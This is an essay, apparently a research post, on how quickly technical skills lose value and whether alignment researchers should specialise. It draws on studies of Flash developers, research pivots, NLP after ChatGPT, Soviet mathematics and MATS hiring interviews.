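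| Graduates in other subjects who worked in computing or engineering (2020 version) | About 40% | 20% within a decade |

The 2018 version claims that the pay advantage of an applied technical degree falls by more than half in the first decade of work. The published abstract says only that it declines rapidly. In both versions, technical graduates' pay kept rising and stayed higher on average, but other graduates narrowed the gap.

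The decline came from the jobs people did rather than their degrees. Among computing and engineering graduates who worked in other occupations, the advantage grew with age, so some of what they learned at university seems to have kept its value in jobs that changed more slowly. The share of all computing and engineering graduates working in those fields fell from 59% at age 26 to 41% at age 50, mostly because people moved into management outside technical fields.

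These patterns may have causes other than obsolescence. The census surveys compare people of different ages in the same years, so older graduates may have studied different material or entered a different labour market. Technical jobs may also offer fewer promotions. Deming and Noray acknowledge that such differences between career ladders probably contribute.

Older newspaper advertisements strengthen the case for obsolescence. In technical jobs, the rate of skill change more than doubled between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s, rose again later that decade, and fell in the 1990s. The extra pay that technical workers aged 23 to 26 received, compared with older ones, followed the same pattern, rising from close to zero in 1974–78 to 24% in the mid-1980s, then falling to 8% by the late 1990s. Employers seem to have paid more for recent training when skills were changing fastest. The fall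 in the 1990s is also evidence against the idea that technical skills have been losing value ever faster.

For an alignment researcher, the results are most useful as a guide to broad technical careers. A computing degree covers far more than one alignment method, and overall demand for computing did not collapse in this period. A specialist in a single method could lose much more, and much faster, without changing these averages.

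### Why citation age is a poor measure of skill

Citations are another sign of how fast a field moves. Deming and Noray mention a 1982 study in which McDowell found that citations to older work fall away faster in physics and chemistry than in history and English. Machine learning researchers also cite a lot of recent work, but the age of the papers they cite may not show how quickly their skills lose value.

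However, a growing field will cite young papers even if nothing in it goes out of date. If output doubles every two years, half of all papers are less than two years old, so a researcher who chose citations at random would cite papers with a median age of two years. In science as a whole, output doubles roughly every 13 years, so the median age would be roughly 13 years.

Researchers also stop citing some ideas because everyone knows them. Hardly anyone who trains a neural network cites the original work on calculating its gradients, though the calculation runs at every training step. Researchers may also keep citing a paper as the standard example of a method that nobody uses any more. They cite recent papers partly to show what is new about their own, and they rarely cite anything for skills such as debugging.

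Citation age can help estimate how much new reading a field demands. A better test of how quickly skills lose value would be to give a current task to researchers who stopped using the relevant method at different times, and measure how long each takes to produce a reliable result.

### One researcher has several half-lives

Even a well-measured average half-life would mislead a researcher whose skills last for very different lengths of time. Suppose 40% of someone's usefulness at work comes from knowing one team's training software, 40% from statistics and 20% from writing. The half-lives below are guesses to illustrate the arithmetic.

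| Skill | Assumed half-life | Share of usefulness now | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training software | 2 years | 40% | 7% | 1% |
| Statistics | 20 years | 40% | 34% | 28% |
| Writing | 40 years | 20% | 18% | 17% |
| Total | | 100% | 59% | 46% |

This researcher loses half of the total in about eight years, but the loss is faster at first and slower later than a steady eight-year half-life would predict, because the software knowledge goes early and what remains is durable. They lose 23% in the first two years, compared with 16% under a steady half-life, and still have 38% after 16 years, compared with 25%. Averaging the three half-lives in proportion to their shares gives almost 17 years, which is an even worse estimate.

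How much of their usefulness a researcher keeps depends heavily on their mix of skills. A colleague with 80% of their usefulness in the software and 10% in each of the other skills would keep only 32% after five years, though both people might call themselves specialists in the same method.

Adding the skills together assumes that each is useful without the others, which is only partly true. Someone who cannot run any current software will struggle to use their statistical skills, so for a while their usefulness may be below 59%. But they can probably learn the new software in a few months, while the colleague may also need to learn statistics.

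## What changing field costs researchers and engineers

A researcher whose skills are losing value can learn new ones, but two large studies seem to conflict on how much people lose by switching. In one, software developers' hourly pay did not fall after a tool they relied on began to disappear. In the other, which covered tens of millions of research papers, the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less likely their new papers were to become influential.

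### What happened to Flash developers

Adobe Flash was a popular set of tools for making online games, advertisements and other interactive web pages. On 29 April 2010 Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, announced in an open letter that the company's phones and tablets would not support it. Flash still worked on most computers, but its long-term prospects now looked poor.

Horton and Tambe (2020), in *The Death of a Technical Skill*, studied the decline of Flash in an online labour market where employers post projects and freelancers bid for them. The number of openings that asked for Flash fell by more than 80% between 2010 and 2015, but the number of applicants per opening stayed roughly constant, and employers found it no easier to fill their openings. Average wages for Flash work kept pace with wages for PHP, a programming language that stayed popular. These results held even though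 Flash took months or years to learn, which might have left many specialists stranded and undercutting one another for the remaining work.

Wages held up because developers left Flash about as fast as the jobs disappeared. Departures peaked roughly five months after the letter, when there were still plenty of Flash openings, and newcomers increasingly chose other skills. Flash work per remaining developer rose from about 40 hours a month to nearly 60.

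### Learning as part of pay

Developers left Flash work even though it paid as well as before. According to the published version of *The Death of a Technical Skill* (2025), this is because developers choose work for what they expect to learn as well as for the wage. Suppose a Flash project and another project each pay $20 an hour and teach skills worth another $8 an hour in future earnings. After the letter, the skills from the Flash project are worth only $1 an hour. Its wage hasn't changed, but its total value to the developer has dropped from $28 an hour to $21, so anyone who can get the other project has a reason to take it.

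The 2020 draft puts this into a simple model in which people work for two periods. In the first they are learners, who produce a fraction y of what an experienced worker produces and earn that fraction of the full wage. Skill A will be useless by the second period, while skill B will last. Someone who starts in A must begin again as a learner in B, so starting in A is worthwhile only if it pays more now. With w for the full wage in each skill and β for the weight people give to future earnings, newcomers find the two choices equally good when

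w(A) ÷ w(B) = 1 + β × (1 − y) ÷ y

If learners produce 60% as much as experienced workers and β is 0.9, the dying skill has to pay 60% more. Wages for a dying skill can therefore rise, as long as employers still need some newcomers. MIT IDE's *The Case for Technological Reskilling* (2020) gives the example of COBOL, an old programming language that paid relatively well for years after it fell out of favour.

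If demand drops so far that employers need no newcomers, however, the same model predicts that the wage will fall until experienced workers would do equally well by starting again elsewhere. In this example, that wage is 40% below what skill B pays. Horton and Tambe think Flash was closer to the milder case, since wages stayed flat and some people kept learning it.

The model also assumes the market for skill B is large enough that people arriving from A don't lower its wages. That was reasonable for Flash, because only about 1,900 developers had used it on a site where more than 250,000 people had applied for work. Alignment has far fewer jobs, so if most specialists in one interpretability method applied to the same few teams in the same year, they would compete with one another and with the people already there.

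### Which developers lost out

Some Flash developers lost income even though hourly wages stayed flat. Horton and Tambe compared 1,397 Flash developers with 1,342 similar developers who had never used it. After the letter, the Flash developers worked about 10% fewer hours than the comparison group. Someone who had worked only on Flash worked an estimated 20% fewer hours, despite sending about 10% more applications. At the same hourly wage, that developer would have earned about a fifth less from the site.

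The oldest third of developers, measured by years since leaving education, lost both hours and hourly pay, while the youngest third lost little or nothing. Younger developers had longer to benefit from a new skill, and they asked for more money to work on Flash than on other projects. The oldest asked for a much smaller premium. Horton and Tambe (2025) suggest that employers who still need an old technology may do well to hire older workers, who have less reason to avoid it.

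How Flash developers fared after the letter depended heavily on their other skills. Those who also knew C++ or Java earned more per hour than those who did not. Those who knew HTML5, which took over much of what Flash had done, got more hours. But developers whose listed skills were mostly Adobe products lost hours, so knowing several related tools did little to protect them.

Experience with Flash only partly carried over to other work. Horton and Tambe estimate that these developers could have earned 39% more per hour in other work by the time of the letter if they had spent their Flash hours on that work instead. In a survey of 186 former Flash developers, more than 60% said learning new skills was an important part of their response, while about 35% said the same of falling back on old ones. Most learned through paid projects. On average, they started bidding on projects when they felt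 about 66% comfortable with a new skill, and asked for about 40% less than the market rate.

The survey shows worse outcomes than the wage records. About half of the respondents reported a significant drop in hours of Flash work, and about 30% reported a significant drop in earnings from it. The survey covered only people still using the site seven years later.

Few of these developers were as specialised as an alignment researcher might be. Half of them had spent 13% or less of their working hours on Flash. The 20% estimate for a pure specialist is therefore based mostly on people who were much less specialised. A doctoral student who has worked only on SAEs could lose more.

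People who lose a whole job also tend to fare worse than people who lose one kind of project. MIT IDE contrasts the Flash result with earlier studies of mass layoffs and plant closures, which found earnings losses of around 15% or more. Flash developers could change direction one project at a time. A researcher whose team closes is more like the laid-off workers.

### How to measure a pivot

For researchers, the best evidence on the cost of moving comes from Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*. They measured how far each paper was from its author's recent work by comparing the journals that the two cited. They counted how many of the paper's references came from each journal, then did the same for everything the author had published in the previous three years. With these two lists of counts as a and b,

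pivot = 1 − (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The fraction is the *cosine similarity* of the lists. Its numerator is the two counts for each journal multiplied together, then added up across all journals. The denominator corrects for the length of the lists, so citing twice as many papers in the same proportions makes no difference. The pivot ranges from 0, when the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as the author's recent work, to 1, when it cites none of those journals.

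A hit is a paper among the 5% most cited in its field and year, so the average hit rate is 5%. Papers with the smallest pivots from their authors' earlier work became hits 7.4% of the time, and papers with the largest pivots 2.2% of the time. This *pivot penalty* has grown over the past five decades, and it also appears in patents.

### Does moving cause the penalty?

Researchers who move far from their first area may differ from those who stay, because some may have run out of ideas there or never been very successful. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, the penalty was smaller but did not disappear. The gap between 7.4% and 2.2% therefore seems to be due partly to who moves and partly to the move itself.

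They studied unplanned moves by using retractions, in which a journal withdraws a published paper. They identified 13,455 retracted papers and compared researchers who had built on them with similar researchers who had not. After a retraction, the affected researchers moved further from their earlier work, and their new papers had less impact. These researchers did not choose when the retraction happened, so running out of ideas is a less likely explanation for the drop in impact. But a retraction may also cast doubt on the work of people who relied on the paper, so the move may not explain the whole drop.

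The COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers to a new subject. Hill and colleagues found about 95,500 papers on COVID-19 from 2020, some by people with almost no background in related work. Papers on the disease were cited unusually often, but those whose authors had moved furthest from their earlier work did worse than those whose authors were already close to the subject. An alignment researcher who moves into a fashionable area could likewise benefit from its popularity but be held back by inexperience.

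The penalty remained in large teams and among researchers who worked with new co-authors, so working with someone who knows the new area may not be enough to avoid it. It also appeared at every career stage.

### Criticisms of the pivot study

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had one independent evaluator review an earlier version of the study. The evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the work (Kao and Reinstein, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, 2025). The evaluator was also concerned that the study said too little about the benefits of pivoting, that rewards might arrive later, that journals' preferences might have changed, and that the study classified work by journal instead of by field (*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, 2025).

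Hill and colleagues answer the last concern well. They repeated the analysis with 154 fields instead of 40,225 journals and still found a penalty, although only 5% of papers then had a pivot above 0.5. The concern about timing is harder to dismiss, because Ke and colleagues describe research in which novel papers took longer to gain recognition.

The concern about benefits matters most to someone considering successive specialisation. Because the measure covers only the previous three years, a researcher who moves and then stays in the new area soon returns to making small pivots. The penalty therefore falls mainly on the first papers after a move. If a researcher had a hit rate of 2.2% in the year after each move and 7.4% in every other year, moving every six years would give an average of 6.5%, and moving every two years would give 4.8%. This example exaggerates the penalty because it uses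 the largest pivots and ignores differences between people who move and people who stay. It still suggests that how often a researcher moves matters more than whether they ever move.

### Why both results can be right

The two studies measured different kinds of success. An employer who needs a web page wants someone good enough to build it, and developers could win such work when they felt 66% comfortable with a new skill. A researcher who is 66% as good as the specialists in an area may find useful work there, but will rarely write one of its most cited papers.

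The developers and researchers also moved different distances. Developers who went from Flash to HTML5 kept the same kinds of client and much of their knowledge of programming and design, while many of the largest pivots in Hill and colleagues' data took researchers to a literature they had not cited for years. Even with the shorter move, the most specialised developers lost working hours.

As deep learning took over, machine learning researchers who moved away from their earlier work published less but had more impact. Bao and colleagues found no point at which moving further stopped helping. This seems to contradict the pivot penalty, but two differences from Hill and colleagues' pivot study probably explain it. First, everyone Bao and colleagues followed was still publishing at the same two conferences, so a move that looked large in the text of their papers might barely have changed which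 venues they cited. Second, their old methods were losing favour, which put those who stayed at an unusual disadvantage. Hill and colleagues averaged over all of science, where most researchers who stay in an area are not in one that is declining.

Researchers who were already successful or belonged to established teams were slower to adapt to deep learning. They had more to lose, and their old approach had worked well for them. Bao and colleagues also argue that funders adjust more slowly than conferences, because grant panels tend to mark down novel proposals. A researcher who moves early could have papers accepted and still struggle to get the next grant.

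### From sparse autoencoders to probes

An experienced SAE researcher who switches to linear probes could probably train one within a day, but would need longer to learn how a probe's good results can mislead.

A journal-based measure would hardly register the move, because Hill and colleagues treat a preprint series as a venue, like a journal, and alignment researchers cite many preprints. The table shows invented reference lists for a researcher who has spent three years on SAEs and then writes one of three new papers.

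| Where the references come from | Last three years, on SAEs | New paper on linear probes | New paper on how people rate AI answers | New paper on AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning preprints | 70% | 60% | 35% | 10% |
| First machine learning conference | 20% | 20% | 15% | 0% |
| Second machine learning conference | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Language-processing conference | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
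| Psychology journal | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Law journal | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Policy journal | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| **Pivot** | | **0.01** | **0.40** | **0.85** |

By this measure, the researcher who switches to probes has moved about as far as someone who writes another SAE paper. Both would belong with the smallest pivots, which had the highest hit rate. So the pivot penalty is not evidence either way on whether changing methods within interpretability has a downside. It is much more relevant to an interpretability researcher who takes up AI law, or to a physicist who moves into alignment.

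Bao and colleagues' text-based measure would probably detect more of the move to probes, because it compares titles and abstracts. But two papers can use different words for work that needs similar skills. Neither measure shows how long a researcher takes to become competent, which is what someone planning a move most needs to know.

### Knowing people in the new field

Part of the difficulty of moving to a distant field is persuading people there to take an outsider seriously. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a penalty for changing discipline even among applicants to doctoral programmes, who have hardly any reputation or professional network to lose. The penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation letter from someone who had published in the new discipline.

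Students who enrolled in a new discipline were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to achieve exceptional publication or citation impact. This fits Hill and colleagues' finding that new co-authors did not remove the penalty for established researchers who changed field. Newcomers still have to learn the subject, even if a contact can vouch for their ability.

Researchers with broad knowledge and contacts seem more willing or able to change fields. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) followed 2,094 high-energy physicists from 2000 to 2019, and those with more diverse knowledge and collaborators changed their research areas more. The study recommends diversifying when the future is uncertain. But its results show how much physicists changed areas, not how well they did afterwards, and the link may arise because people who enjoy variety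 both collect diverse contacts and change topics often.

### Language-processing researchers after ChatGPT

A change in a field can be very hard on researchers even if they stay in it. Natural language processing, the study of how computers can handle human language, changed in this way when large language models began to do many of its tasks. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers about it.

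GPT-3 shocked some researchers in 2020. Christopher Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tried it on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations and thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalled that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, many problems researchers were working on disappeared in a day. At a leading conference a week later, people kept asking one another what was left to work on.

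R. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, said that researchers often lose a single project when someone else does it first, but that ChatGPT ended whole types of research. Researchers who specialise in a problem because methods change too quickly therefore still face a risk. Christopher Potts of Stanford had often worked on classifying whether a sentence expressed a positive or negative emotion. Knowing several methods for that task would not have helped much once the field stopped treating it as central.

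As with Flash developers, the change was harder on some people than others, but here the young had the most to fear. Callison-Burch pointed out that tenure helped, while some doctoral students formed support groups. Liam Dugan, then a doctoral student, said that people who had already started their dissertations "had to pivot hard". Nobody he knew quit, though some became cynical or stopped trying very hard. At the AI company Hugging Face, Nazneen Rajani's manager told her that the company had dismissed part of the research team. He advised her that if she wanted to stay, she should choose between building language models and training existing ones to follow instructions. She then helped reproduce ChatGPT's methods in the open, which helped her raise money for her own company.

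A young Flash developer could learn a new skill through a series of small paid projects while the old work declined over several years. A doctoral student three years into a dissertation has done most of their work on one topic and may have only a year or two of funding left. The change in the student's field was also more sudden. In Horton and Tambe's model, even experienced workers lose when demand collapses suddenly.

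Some people had more warning than others. Callison-Burch said GPT-3 had prepared him for ChatGPT. Sam Bowman, then at New York University and now at Anthropic, checked submissions to a public benchmark and noticed that more and more of the progress came from scaling up old or simple ideas. But warnings were easy to misread. In the summer of 2017, McCoy's research team discussed whether to look into transformers, the design behind today's language models, and decided they were a passing fad.

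Much of what these researchers knew still helped with new questions. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India became interested in how models handle other cultures. For example, a maths problem about sharing a key lime pie makes little sense in Hindi to people who have never heard of the dish. Yejin Choi of Stanford tested the limits of the new models and showed that some were suddenly very bad at multiplying three- or four-digit numbers. Julian Michael, who had studied language processing as a doctoral student, became an alignment researcher.

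In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) saw a precedent in the mid-2000s, when large statistical models transformed machine translation. They argued that some problems remain after such changes, including how to evaluate systems realistically and how to get enough of the right data. Alignment researchers face similar problems when they test models.

Some researchers disagreed that the field had lost its subject. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen was not worried, because she did not think researchers had solved language. Emily Bender of the University of Washington considered the shift towards chatbots a dead end. Researchers who shared these views had less reason to abandon their old questions, but they still had to find funders and reviewers who agreed. Julie Kallini, who started her doctorate at Stanford in 2023, chose to learn the fundamentals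 of machine learning well instead of specialising only in trends that might not last.

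## Whether fast change favours specialists or generalists

ChatGPT left many language-processing specialists with less to work on, but fast change can also give specialists more to do if it brings new results that few other people know how to use. The best evidence for this comes from mathematics, where the collapse of the Soviet Union brought decades of little-known results to some fields almost at once and hardly any to others.

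### What the collapse released

Soviet mathematicians needed special permission to publish abroad, and the authorities read their letters to foreign colleagues. Working in isolation, they developed different strengths from mathematicians elsewhere. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) reports that in the late 1980s Soviet authors published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, although Americans published about three times as many papers overall.

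Contact between American and Soviet mathematicians increased quickly around 1990. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told The New York Times that a problem had stumped him for 20 years, and that nobody in America had been able to help, before a Soviet visitor told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. Over the following years, the share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled.

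In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019) used the collapse to test whether the pace of change in a field affects who does well there. They reasoned that new ideas usually combine existing ones. In a slow field, specialists gradually use up the promising combinations, while generalists can bring in ideas from elsewhere. In a fast field, new results keep arriving, and specialists can see sooner which gaps those results fill, while generalists have to keep up with several fields at once.

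Simply comparing fast fields with slow ones would not test this, because good researchers may move into a field that is starting to advance quickly and speed it up further. Studying the collapse avoids much of this problem, because hardly anyone who chose a specialism in the early 1980s expected it.

### Who counted as a specialist

The three researchers used a database in which editors assign every mathematics paper to a subfield, 33 of them in theoretical mathematics. For each mathematician they calculated a diversification index from the papers published between 1980 and 1989:

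D = 1 − √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₃₃²)

Each s is the share of the person's papers in one subfield. If someone splits their papers equally between two subfields, D is 1 − √(0.25 + 0.25), or 0.29.

| How the papers divide between subfields | D | How the study treats this person |
|---|---|---|
| All in one | 0 | Specialist |
| 80% in one, 20% in another | 0.18 | Left out |
| Half in each of two | 0.29 | Generalist |
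| A quarter in each of four | 0.50 | Generalist |

The highest score in the sample was 0.53, so even the broadest generalists concentrated on a few subfields. The second row is the closest match to a T-shaped researcher, and the main results do not cover such people. A mathematician who read widely but published in only one subfield would count as a specialist.

The index also can't distinguish someone who always worked in two subfields from a successive specialist who spent five years in each. Teodoridis and colleagues did check whether people became noticeably broader or narrower over time, and found no sign that they had.

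The sample contained 6,358 mathematicians outside the Soviet Union, all with at least four papers from before the collapse. The generalists had published more than the specialists, partly because people who write more papers have more chances to appear in a second subfield. The researchers therefore also compared a smaller sample, in which they matched each of 2,038 specialists with a generalist who had a similar publication record. They excluded papers with Soviet co-authors, so the results cannot come from working directly with Soviet mathematicians.

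The researchers ranked the 33 subfields by how much Soviet mathematicians had contributed to each. Integral equations came first and Fourier analysis second. They classed mathematicians as working in a faster-changing field if their earlier work was among the 10% most exposed to the subfields where Soviet mathematicians had contributed most.

### What happened to their output

The main measure was citation-weighted output, which counts each paper as one plus the number of citations it later received.

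The researchers analysed this output with a *triple-difference* design, which makes three comparisons in turn:

1. How did each group's output change after 1989?
2. How much better or worse was the change for specialists than for generalists?
3. How did that gap in faster fields differ from the gap in slower ones?

The third comparison cancels out anything that affected specialists in every field. For example, if journals had started to prefer interdisciplinary work in the 1990s, specialists would have suffered in both kinds of field. The comparison assumes that, without the collapse, the gap between specialists and generalists would have changed in the same way in both. The researchers found no sign that the gaps were diverging in the years before 1989.

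In slower fields, specialists produced about 22% less citation-weighted work than generalists, after allowing for earlier differences between them. In faster fields, specialists' output relative to generalists' was about 83% higher than it was in slower fields. Specialists in faster fields therefore produced about 43% more than generalists (0.78 × 1.83 ≈ 1.43). INSEAD Knowledge overstates this lead when it says specialists published 83% more papers than generalists.

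The table combines the study's estimates to show how all four groups did after 1989, given what each had produced before. Generalists in slower fields are set at 100.

| | Slower fields | Faster fields |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 100 | 64 |
| Specialists | 78 | 90 |

Specialists gained on generalists in faster fields mostly because generalists did worse there. Generalists in faster fields produced over a third less than those in slower fields, while specialists in faster fields produced about 16% more than those in slower fields. On these figures, the safest combination was to be a generalist in a slow field, although Teodoridis and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons between faster and slower fields.

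The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The 83% estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 174%. The estimate was about 117% in the matched sample and 37% for a simple count of papers. Specialists in faster fields also published more papers that reached the most-cited 5%, so they were not just publishing more routine work.

### Collaborators and the check on Japan

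Specialists in faster fields also attracted more collaborators. In slower fields, their number of collaborators fell by about 10% relative to generalists'. In faster fields, it rose by 40% to 58% against that baseline, depending on the sample and on whether repeat collaborators counted.

Teodoridis and colleagues think specialists understood the new results better, which made other mathematicians keener to work with them and so increased their lead. They suggest generalists then had more trouble finding good partners and getting attention for their work. The data fit this explanation, but people who produce good papers also attract collaborators, so it is hard to know whether the collaborations or the good papers came first.

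To test whether generalists lost out because Soviet émigré mathematicians were competing for the same jobs, the researchers repeated the analysis for Japan. Japan is strong in mathematics, but Borjas and Doran count only seven Soviet émigrés there, in a community of nearly 5,000. The pattern was the same, and competition for local jobs can hardly explain it there.

### Why many American mathematicians lost out

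Borjas and Doran's findings for the United States were much gloomier. They measured how closely the mix of fields in each American mathematician's earlier papers resembled the Soviet mix, then compared the mathematicians' output before and after 1992. Those whose mix matched perfectly then published about 0.13 fewer papers a year than those whose mix was unrelated. Over 17 years that is 2.2 papers, about a third of what the average American mathematician published in the period.

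The quarter of mathematicians with the most overlap also wrote about 18% fewer papers that ended up among the 10% most cited. Among mathematicians in their first ten years of publishing, a perfect match roughly tripled the rate at which people stopped publishing. Borjas and Doran found no clear effect on this rate among more experienced mathematicians.

After Soviet mathematicians emigrated to the United States, American mathematicians published less in total than their earlier record predicted, and the émigrés' papers roughly filled the gap. Borjas and Doran attribute the decline to competition. The 336 émigrés who settled in the United States averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, against fewer than seven for Americans, while the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in the mathematics departments that train PhD students barely grew, from 6,008 in 1990–91 to 6,147 four years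 later.

These findings can be true even if specialists had an advantage, because the two studies made different comparisons. Borjas and Doran compared people close to Soviet topics with people far from them, and did not separate specialists from generalists. If generalists close to those topics lost heavily and specialists gained a little, the average for that group could still fall.

The samples differed too. Borjas and Doran included Americans who had published only one paper, many of whom had insecure academic careers. Teodoridis and colleagues required four papers and looked at mathematicians worldwide. The losses were larger in countries that took in more émigrés and whose mathematicians competed more in international journals. Borjas and Doran found no clear loss in Japan. The differences probably explain much of the disagreement, although nobody has checked this by running one group's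 analysis on the other's sample.

An alignment specialist could be in the Americans' position. Suppose a breakthrough in interpretability attracts several hundred experienced machine learning researchers. People who already specialise in interpretability will understand the new results sooner than most, but they may have to compete for the same few jobs with newcomers who have stronger publication records. Early-career researchers would be most at risk from this competition.

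Working with the newcomers may help. Americans close to Soviet topics who co-wrote papers with an émigré produced neither fewer nor more highly cited papers after 1992. But this may be because the émigrés chose the strongest partners.

### The Kinect and motion sensing

The Soviet results were hard to use without years of training. Researchers who study how computers can track movement encountered a very different kind of advance in November 2010, when Microsoft launched the Kinect, a motion-sensing add-on for its Xbox 360 games console. Hackers soon released free software that made it work with other devices. Researchers could now buy a cheap gadget to capture movement in three dimensions, which had previously required them to write complex algorithms.

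Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, compared people who had already published on motion sensing with people who had not. Both groups later produced more research, on more varied subjects, and the effect was stronger among the outsiders. One outsider, who had worked on sound waves, began to develop ways to detect seizures in infants from combined audio and video.

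The insiders were still needed. Those who had concentrated most on motion sensing gained more than the others, probably because the Kinect automated only part of their work. One researcher told Furman and Teodoridis that the interesting questions had shifted from capturing motion to using it, for example in robots.

However, teams came to depend less on these specialists. In *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, Teodoridis reports that the fall in cost reduced the need to include a motion-sensing specialist, and that specialists from other areas entered the field by working with generalists. Nagle and Teodoridis studied only people with no experience of motion sensing, so the advantage they found for diversified researchers was also among newcomers. Depth therefore helped researchers already in the field, while newcomers benefited from breadth.

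### Change that adds and change that replaces

The Soviet results were an *additive change*, meaning they added to what specialists already knew. A proof stays true, so a specialist in integral equations lost no knowledge when new theorems were proved, and needed the old knowledge to use them. In a *replacing change*, a new method does the job of an old one, and skill in the old one becomes less useful or useless.

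Teodoridis and colleagues claim only that specialists gain from the first kind. They point out that some discoveries overturn a field's foundations, as Einstein's physics did with Newton's. Specialists may then have no advantage over generalists from their methods, and earlier research suggests that specialists tend to resist such changes. The mathematicians' experience could not test this, because nothing they relied on had turned out to be wrong.

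Other evidence suggests that change is harder on specialists when new methods replace old ones. The most specialised Flash developers lost the most hours of work, and when deep learning took over, machine learning researchers who moved away from their earlier work had more impact than those who stayed close to it. Newcomers also have less to learn when old methods are replaced.

Whether an alignment researcher should specialise therefore depends on the kind of change as well as its pace. A field can move fast by publishing a hundred useful results a year about one method, which rewards people who know that method well. It can also move fast by abandoning its main method every two years, in which case those people repeatedly have to start again.

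### Which kind alignment has had

Most episodes in alignment have included some of each kind of change. Nobody has measured how specialists and generalists fared in them, so the classification below is a rough judgement.

| Episode | What it added | What it replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO), 2023 | A simpler way to train on people's preferences | Separate reward models and reinforcement learning, where developers adopted it |
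| Larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs), 2023–24 | Many new findings about what happens inside language models | Very little |
| Google DeepMind's release of ready-made SAEs, 2024 | A tool for people who had never trained an SAE | Some of the need for people who could train one |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, 2024–25 | New uses for reinforcement learning | Reward models for maths and code |
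| Tests of SAEs against linear probes, 2025 | Evidence about where SAEs fail | SAEs, for detecting things researchers can already label |
| Natural language autoencoders, 2026 | Descriptions of a model's activations in ordinary words | SAEs, in some audits |
| The return to studying neurons, 2025–26 | A way to study networks without training an SAE first | If the idea is right, much of the reason for building SAEs |

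The growth of SAE research in 2023 and 2024 comes closest to the Soviet case, because findings arrived quickly and people who had already trained SAEs could build on them first. Ready-made SAEs were more like the Kinect, because they let researchers who knew a lot about deception or biology but had never trained an SAE look for relevant latents. Teams then had less reason to recruit someone mainly to train SAEs.

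The return to neurons would come closest to overturning foundations, because it challenges superposition, the idea that made SAEs seem necessary. An SAE specialist has the most to lose if it succeeds, and perhaps the most reason to resist it, but they also know which results a theory based on neurons would have to explain.

Some of the biggest upheavals fit neither category. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned to policy and OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, there was no new method that researchers' deep knowledge of the old work could help them use.

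The same change can replace a specialist's method and add to knowledge of the problem they study. For example, natural language autoencoders gave researchers who study hidden motives another way to find them, but they also compete with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the only method some researchers work on.

A subfield such as Fourier analysis contains many methods and open questions, so it resembles interpretability more than a single tool such as SAEs. The Soviet mathematicians' experience is therefore some evidence for specialising in interpretability while new results are arriving quickly, but much weaker evidence for specialising in one of its tools.

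A researcher could try to tell the two kinds of change apart by watching who does the best work with the newest results. If most of them have years of experience in the area, the old knowledge is still needed, but if newcomers catch up within a few months, it may not be. This sign can come late, though. SAE research would have looked additive for most of 2024, only months before disappointing comparisons with linear probes came out.

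## What AI safety employers want and how AI tools change it

Employers also have to guess which skills will stay useful when they choose whom to pay to do alignment research. MATS, whose fellowship pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, has twice interviewed people who hire or fund such researchers. Both times, MATS found strong demand for people who could run good experiments quickly on existing research agendas. By late 2025, many employers also expected AI tools to take over much of that work.

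### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS, draws on 31 interviews from the winter and spring of 2024 with senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and others. It describes three types of people, which the last two columns below loosely relate to depth and breadth.

| Type | What they do | Where they tend to be deep | Where they tend to be broad |
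|---|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Runs experiments in quick cycles, using each result to choose the next | Machine learning, programming and experimental work | Varies, since some work on many different projects |
| Connector | Links experiments to theory and starts new lines of research | Arguments about how AI could go wrong and how to prevent it | Research literature, sometimes well outside machine learning |
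| Amplifier | Manages people and projects, or explains research to others | Management and communication | Enough knowledge of the research to follow it |

An Iterator can be a specialist or a generalist. The study's main example, Ethan Perez, has contributed to a wide range of empirical projects. So an employer hiring Iterators wants depth in a discipline and in general research skill, and may not care whether they have spent years on one method.

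Connectors are closer to T-shaped researchers. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that Connectors stand out for carrying knowledge between fields. When Kidd asked Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research how to produce more people like him, Shlegeris suggested reading game theory, evolutionary biology, history and psychology. But yams and colleagues thought the best training for reasoning about AI safety was to do a lot of it while debating others in the field, so wide reading alone would not make someone a Connector.

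Amplifiers overlap with non-research generalists, though Kidd expects them to be more technical than most operations staff. He compares them to technical programme managers at software companies, who may write little code but have to understand the engineers' work.

### Who wanted whom in 2024

| Employer or funder | Highest priority | Next priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the leading AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
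| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

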